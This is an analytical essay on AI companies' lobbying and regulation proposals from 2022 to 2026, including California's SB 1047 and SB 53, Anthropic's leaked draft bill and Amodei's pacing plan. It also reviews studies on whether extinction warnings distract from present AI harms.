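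The claim also makes developers look like the only experts. Outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without the company's permission, and few officials could interpret the test results. In October 2026 Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said the company wrote a bill because policymakers had wanted to know what its ideas would look like as one (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Governments depend on the companies partly for budget reasons, since they could hire more experts of their own, as they do to inspect banks.

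One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can revise them overnight, whereas a statute may be out of date before it takes effect if AI changes every few months. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, but he does so to introduce proposals for binding law. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". On 29 September 2026 the frontier companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Twelve days earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and had asked whether the industry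 should be allowed to police itself at all.

A threat to the whole country also seems too big for a state legislature to handle. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single national law on the more ordinary ground that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. That argument doesn't depend on how powerful AI is, and could equally be made about food labels. An official who thinks the nation's survival is at stake has a further reason to override state laws, which is known as preemption. If Congress preempts state laws without passing rules of its own, companies have fewer obligations than before.

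None of these conclusions has to follow. A legislator who believes AI is extremely dangerous could equally want government inspectors, strict rules now and additional state-level protections.

### Altman in Washington, OpenAI in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked for a federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts.

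The licensing agency, which Congress never created, would have burdened OpenAI, Google and anyone else near the frontier. Altman said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. It is therefore hard to accuse him of trying to crush every start-up, although a licence requirement might still have protected OpenAI from one about to become a serious rival.

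In a September 2022 paper to European officials, OpenAI objected to a proposal to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. That label would have brought requirements for transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. TIME obtained the paper from the European Commission under freedom of information rules and published it in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not apply the label to all general-purpose systems.

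The two positions are easiest to reconcile if Altman wanted strict rules for powerful systems nobody had built yet and light ones for the product OpenAI was selling. He may also have changed his mind by the time he testified, since OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT. But eight days after the Senate hearing he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, a remark he withdrew within days.

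The effect of OpenAI's paper is hard to judge because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes. The final Act, adopted in 2024, still regulates OpenAI. It requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Makers of models that pose such a risk must also test them and report serious incidents.

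Like the American giants, the French start-up Mistral wanted lighter rules. In November 2023, after Mistral's lobbying, France joined Germany and Italy in proposing that makers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral's supporters argued that Europe needed its own AI companies. They also invoked high stakes, but they feared dependence on America rather than extinction.

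In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Two years earlier, he had asked them for a licensing agency. OpenAI had since become much larger, so if he had wanted licensing mainly to keep out smaller competitors, he would have had more reason to want it in 2025. His reversal fits better with the view that companies talk about danger while regulation is distant and resist regulation as it approaches, though it also fits an honest change of mind about China.

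### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious American attempt to make frontier companies prepare for a catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

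OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that AI should be regulated federally because of its implications for national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with the bill, said the state should probably pass it.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and asked them to allow enforcement only after harm had occurred. They accepted many of its changes. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain. Anthropic had used its influence to weaken the bill before giving it qualified support. A company might do that because it thinks a flawed law is better than none, or because it wants a reputation for caution while giving up little.

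The $100 million threshold exempted almost every start-up, but many investors in start-ups fought the bill anyway. They worried that Meta would stop publishing open models if it could be sued over what other people did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

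A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and must not retaliate against employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

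Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company already published the kind of plan the bill required, so supporting it meant little change. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. This would have spared companies duplicate work but also let a voluntary agreement replace a state law.

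Newsom vetoed the bill that would have burdened frontier companies more, and the bill that passed mostly wrote existing practice into law. The veto had several causes besides lobbying, and two bills are too few to establish a pattern.

### Laws against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules that March, and lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly supported the ban. Its backers said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China win. The ban would have saved the companies money, but people would have lost the protection of the state laws. The bill included no national AI safety rules to replace those laws.

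Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that ten years was too long to stop states from regulating it. Supporters of the ban also expected AI to transform the world, but concluded that nothing should slow it down. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

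In December 2025, Trump tried another way, signing an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to identify burdensome ones and consider withholding some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, so much depends on how judges rule. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado's AI law as the test case.

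The main bills of 2026 offer federal rules in exchange for limits on the states. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft by two House members, one from each party, that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". This is a better deal for the public than the ten-year ban, because it is shorter and comes with federal rules. But it is a good deal only if those rules are stronger than the ones the states would otherwise have written.

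Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The bill's supporters want room for experiments, and they appeal to AI's promise far more than to its danger.

By early December Congress had enacted none of these. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

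### Who pays after a catastrophe

OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill, SB 3444, reported by Wired in April 2026, is the clearest case of a company backing a law that addresses catastrophes and protects developers from liability for them. The bill concerned "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer would not be liable for such harms if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly.

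OpenAI said it supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a reasonable argument for some protection from liability, since a company cannot foresee everything its customers will do, and fear of unlimited damages might keep a useful product off the market.

But the bill would also have weakened the company's reason to be careful. Suppose a developer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that its model will cause $5 billion in damage through ordinary carelessness. If it would have to pay for the damage, it should be willing to spend up to $5 million to remove the risk. If publishing a report protects it from liability, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than the report costs. It would still care about its reputation and its customers, but the victims, their insurers or the taxpayer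 would bear the $5 billion loss.

Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill, according to a later report in Wired. Its position has a commercial side, because a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals expects to lose less from liability than they do, though it would still be giving up valuable protection from it.

Members of Congress have proposed both reducing and increasing liability for AI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publish technical details of those models. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and make it easier for people harmed by them to sue.

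### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company had not expected the public to read it, so the draft is some of the best evidence of what Anthropic was willing to accept.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators as long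 as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

The word "imminent" fits poorly with a company's warnings about losing control of AI. Evaluators might believe that a model has a 1% chance of eventually escaping and killing a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but the company's lawyers could argue that a small chance of disaster at an unknown date is not imminent. The test is better suited to a model that is about to help someone attack a power grid.

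Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim also says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That could happen if courts treated the draft's narrow test as the limit of the government's power. Officials have reportedly already held back several unreleased models without such a law, and a company could use the new test to resist similar action.

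Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI down were not ready to be written as legal text. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may circulate a draft that falls short of its ideal, but thinks it is a bad sign that Anthropic offered these terms as a starting point. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates reacted angrily.

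Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, which he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Many start-ups could afford that, and training will get cheaper. California's threshold is ten times higher, which raises the cost to about $140 million. Its revenue test also spares a young company the heaviest requirements, even if the company trains a large model.

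The two complaints are compatible, because a bill can burden too many small companies with evaluations and still make it too hard to stop the most dangerous model. A large frontier company would be fairly comfortable with such a bill.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table gives estimates of who would bear the cost of each element.

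| Proposal | Burden on Anthropic | Burden on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Fairly low, since it already publishes risk reports | Higher for companies that publish less |
| Compulsory tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block releases and internal training | High if one of its models fails | High if one of theirs fails |
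| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's | Low, since it has already let them in | Higher for companies that have not |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next | High if it is in the lead | Possibly lower for a company close behind |
| Limits on training or releasing more capable models without matching gains in safety | High if it is in the lead | High for a company whose safety work is weak |

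Requiring risk assessments and resident evaluators would mostly make rivals do what Anthropic already does. These requirements may be good policy, but asking for them is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. Compulsory tests would be a bigger sacrifice, because someone outside the company could then stop a model on which it had spent billions.

How much the waiting period would burden Anthropic depends on how the rule is drafted. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, and a rival finishes an equally good one 60 days later. If both must wait 75 days before using their models for research, Anthropic still starts 60 days ahead. But if the wait applies only to a model better than any already in existence, the rival does not have to wait and can start 15 days before Anthropic. Legislators could ask Anthropic which version it prefers to learn how much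 it would give up.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of its own, but only for 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. One would also expect the difference if Amodei believes his own argument that no company can safely slow down much unless the law makes its competitors slow down too. Anthropic's other steps were more expensive. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh reports that it was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

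A company interested only in a reputation for caution might hesitate to accept these drawbacks. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, however. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced it. The company also published its work on cryptography that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay.

Some people who share Amodei's fears think he asked for too little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests his proposal in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasters' assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, but it suggests that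 the waiting period alone would not provide the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading Amodei's new essay. Amodei still rejects a complete stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

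Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum standard, leaving states "free to go further in most areas". He wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages and agrees with them. On state laws, Amodei's essay seems to back away from the October draft, and Anthropic's next draft will show whether its lobbyists have done the same. He sacrifices much less by supporting three bills on chip exports, because their burden would fall on Nvidia and on Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

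#### Sacks's reply

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He explained that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

He is right that testing and reporting cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. But if the law applies only to companies near the frontier, most makers of small custom models would have nothing to comply with. His objection is much stronger against the October draft, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, than against the November outline. It would become strong again if Congress adopted the outline with a low threshold, or if a small business became legally responsible for a frontier model by adapting it.

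Sacks's theory also does not easily explain the waiting period or the limits on capability, which would hold back the companies with the best models and give others time to catch up. A market leader trying to protect itself would more naturally ask for paperwork. Advocates of AI safety disagree with Sacks for a different reason. They worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

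### A ban built on the companies' warnings

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that the list of traits is broad enough to make some of today's AI illegal.

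Sanders accepted the companies' description of the danger, as he had at his earlier panel, but he drew a conclusion they reject. The bill would harm almost no one except frontier companies, their investors, and anyone who would have benefited from the products. It has not become law.

In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human direction. The ban's goal is close to that of Amodei's waiting period, which he presents as a way to prevent "full" self-improvement. An executive's warning can therefore move the debate towards stricter rules than the executive wants.

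### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes what it regards as excessive state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors included Marc Andreessen's firm a16z and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, according to The New York Times. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

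On these early figures, the groups that wanted lighter regulation had more than nine times the $20 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action, on the other side. Public First Action had other donors, so the gap between the two sides was smaller. The gift is still stronger evidence than an essay that Anthropic wanted some regulation, because the company cannot recover money spent on elections even if its reputation doesn't benefit. It does not show which regulation Anthropic wanted, and the leaked draft is a reason to look into that.

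Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, concluded after the November vote that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It did not think AI had decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters had other worries about AI, such as jobs and electricity bills, and a candidate's victory is weak evidence of what they thought about the risk of extinction from AI.

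The advertisements also make the results hard to interpret. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, although a co-founder of Palantir was among the group's donors. Voters learn nothing about AI policy from such advertisements, but other legislators may conclude that sponsoring an AI law would make them targets too.

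On 30 November Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before going further. Brockman had helped fund a campaign against state rules in the same election cycle as this call for global restraint. The two positions are consistent if he thinks only national or international rules are suitable, but would look less so if he also opposed a federal bill containing such limits.

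### What studies of lobbying have found

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly in the United States. OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying disclosures, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Companies must disclose which subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for, so these figures don't show whether they wanted strict rules or none.

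Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up the lobbying spending that 733 technology companies and associations had declared in the EU's register. The total in 2025 was €151 million a year, about a third more than in 2023, and ten companies accounted for €49 million of it. The figures cover all digital policy, not only AI, and depend on accurate self-reporting.

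*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

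This gives more support to Kayser-Bril, who thinks executives use warnings to escape regulation, than to Sacks, who thinks they use warnings to obtain it. But the interviews record what 17 people believed, and the researchers did not measure whether agenda-setting changed any law. A stronger study would compare successive drafts of many bills with what each company privately requested. TIME's documents and Politico's leak each allow that comparison for only one company and one bill.

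*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares recent public statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. A company that stays vague can get credit for supporting the idea of regulation while still opposing each bill.

### How the companies differ

AI companies have asked legislators for different things. Anthropic has supported binding rules most often, but it weakened SB 1047 before partly endorsing it, and it privately offered Congress a bill that many safety advocates found unacceptable. OpenAI called for licences in 2023 and opposed state laws in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it backed a shield from liability and called for shared limits. Meta has opposed binding rules most consistently, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI,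 Anthropic and Google signed.

Google opposed SB 1047 and has tended to prefer international arrangements. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis endorsed a global pact proposed by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation", which does not commit Microsoft to supporting any particular law.

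The table groups the cases by how each company or its allies used the claim that AI has vast power. It omits the ban on superintelligence because the ban's sponsors have no AI company to protect or restrain.

| Pattern | Case | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Danger invoked to obtain protective rules | OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill, 2026 | Well: the bill is about mass death and shields developers from lawsuits |
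| | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Partly: it overrides some state laws and makes blocking a model hard, but adds compulsory evaluation |
| | Altman's request for licences, 2023 | Weakly: a licence could have kept out rivals, but he wanted to spare small developers |
| Stakes invoked to prevent rules | The ten-year ban on state laws and the executive order, 2025 | Well: supporters relied on the race with China |
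| | OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, 2024 | Well: it cited national security as a reason to leave the matter to Washington |
| | OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2022 | Partly: it resisted a rule, but mainly by saying that its model was not high-risk |
| Danger invoked for rules costly to the speaker | Amodei's five proposals, November 2026 | Well for outside power to block models and for limits on capability, poorly for steps Anthropic already takes |
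| | Anthropic's support for SB 1047, 2024 | Partly: the bill would have cost it something, but it first asked for weaker enforcement |
| | Anthropic's support for SB 53, 2025 | Weakly: the law required little that it was not already doing |

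## Do extinction warnings draw attention from present harms?

California's frontier AI law covers catastrophes and leaves harms such as a wrongly refused loan to other laws. Bender, the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch's Kayser-Bril fear that legislators will neglect those other laws because talk of extinction distracts them, journalists and the public from harms AI is causing now. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis.

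The claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms can mean that this attention falls, or only that it grows more slowly than it would have without the warnings. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles on the dangers of AI in one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 400 the next year, 200 of them about present harms. Coverage of present harms has more than tripled, but its share has fallen from 60% to 50%. Whether the warnings drew attention from present harms depends on what the newspaper would have published instead, which might have been more articles about those harms or more about unrelated subjects.

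### The argument and its premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from blog posts, news reports and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame that debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
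2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about existential risk. Executives also had a large say in tobacco and energy policy, so their prominence in AI policy needs no special explanation.

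The evidence for the other two effects is even weaker. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. That year California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported. Uuk, one of the seven, works for a campaign group that would suffer if people accepted those claims. Their doubts about cause and effect are still reasonable, but a lack of evidence for a link doesn't show that there is none. The Gemini case also proves little, because everyone could see those pictures, while a program that ranks job applicants unfairly seldom embarrasses its maker so publicly.

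Extinction warnings could draw some attention from present harms. A developer worried about bias might spend time cleaning toxic material out of the training data, which someone worried about losing control of AI might consider useless. In such cases, work on one concern takes engineers away from the other.

### What headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the hypothesis most directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing similar across the groups, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines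 in the style of The New York Times.

Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Depending on the study, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

In Study 3, which included all three measures, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took the statements about catastrophe literally.

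The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have looked significant by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
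|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
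| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

One result favours the critics. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value was just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of 0.42 among Americans is unlikely. Study 3 had no British participants, so it cannot rule out such a fall among British people.

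The other changes in how people saw present harms were all upward, though only one was clearly larger than chance would explain. If anything, reading that AI may end the world makes people slightly more likely to believe that it can also spread misinformation.

The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This supports Bender's claim that a warning makes AI sound powerful. It doesn't show that the warning would help sell AI, because a person can believe that AI might start a war and still doubt that it can do accounting.

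Participants read the headlines and gave their ratings in the same session. Years of such headlines might affect people differently, but an experiment this short cannot measure that.

### Humanlike wording and the word "god"

Bender objects to sentences that make the machine the subject because she thinks they hide the people responsible. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either the language models behind chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

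The humanlike wording had little or no effect on people's opinions, including how much they blamed developers when AI caused harm. This counts against Bender's objection, at least after a single sitting, though Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over time.

Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about losing control of AI. The excerpts evidently changed opinions more than humanlike wording did, but the comparison is rough because Hou and colleagues measured the 97 against their own earlier answers, whereas they compared readers of the humanlike text with readers of the plain one.

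These changes fit badly with the idea that danger is good advertising, since few companies would want an advertisement that made people think worse of their product and doubt its safety tests. Investors may react differently, because they can profit from a technology they dislike.

The public rarely compares AI to a god. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). About a tenth compared it to a tool and another tenth to a brain. About 1% (141 people) compared it to a god or something similar, though the comparison became more common over the period.

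People who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more and to be more willing to use it, even after Cheng and colleagues allowed for age, sex, race and how much AI they already used. One participant explained that AI is like a god "because It knows everything". These people seem to have been thinking of a helpful source of knowledge rather than the destroyer in the executives' warnings. Cheng and colleagues say their data cannot show cause and effect, so thinking of AI as a god may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may choose a flattering comparison.

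### How newsrooms, funders and legislatures divide their time

A survey of readers does not measure how a committee divides its time. If a committee can hold ten hearings on AI in a year and gives four of them to extinction, at most six are left for present harms, even if every member worries about those harms as much as before. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly think that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open the effects on funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

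Attention is easiest to count in news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI. The articles were published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of them, social harms such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related harms in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

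Damage to the environment appeared in only 1.9%, so a critic could fairly complain that journalists wrote about extinction almost four times as often as about AI's use of energy and water. But if editors had dropped the extinction articles, they would not necessarily have run environmental ones instead.

The same researchers' *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries and uses different categories. In American articles, social, economic and environmental harms again came first, at 37.3%, while the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 20%. That category is too broad to show how much of the coverage was about extinction. Both studies exclude most paywalled articles, and neither measures prominence, although one front-page article about human extinction may reach more legislators than ten reports on hiring software.

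Research funding is harder to trace. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving money and that web searches on the subject had held steady or grown. Extinction warnings could still have diverted some money, because funding for AI ethics might have grown faster without them. But a donor who pays for work on extinction risk might otherwise have funded pandemic research, not AI ethics. A researcher could test for diversion by following the same foundations for several years to see whether their grants for work on bias shrank as their grants for work on catastrophe grew.

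Legislators' attention is better documented. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classifies 210 bills from 42 American states in 2025 that could affect private companies. Frontier and other general-purpose models were the main subject of 2.9% of the bills, and AI safety was the main subject of 5.4%. Bills on employment, health care or automated decisions with serious consequences made up 30%. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, which uses a broader definition, shows the number of state AI bills rising from 635 in 2024 to 1,208 in 2025.

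Present harms again dominated state AI legislation in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and passed 14 of them. Most of the new chatbot laws require operators to warn people that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm. At least six other laws restrict how health insurers use AI.

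Far fewer states acted on frontier models. Illinois became the third to pass a law on catastrophic risks, after California and New York. The Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier companies but did not require the companies to assess risks or report incidents.

#### The harm that did lose out

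Brennen also describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the leading law of this kind in 2024, and its legislators scaled it back considerably in 2026. Gebru, Bender and Hanna accuse the industry of pushing aside harms such as algorithmic discrimination, so this collapse is the strongest evidence for their view.

But the known causes have little to do with extinction. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups attacked broad laws like Colorado's as threats to innovation and American competitiveness. Brennen thinks federal pressure also influenced which laws states passed. Trump's order against state AI laws made exceptions for child safety and data centres, and states were very active in both areas.

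Critics could still blame the hopeful side of the machine-god framing. Supporters of preemption had appealed to AI's importance and the race with China. If that argument helped to weaken Colorado's law, then a claim about AI's enormous power did harm people who face discrimination. But these supporters were arguing that America must hurry, and a legislator who feared extinction would have had more reason to slow down.

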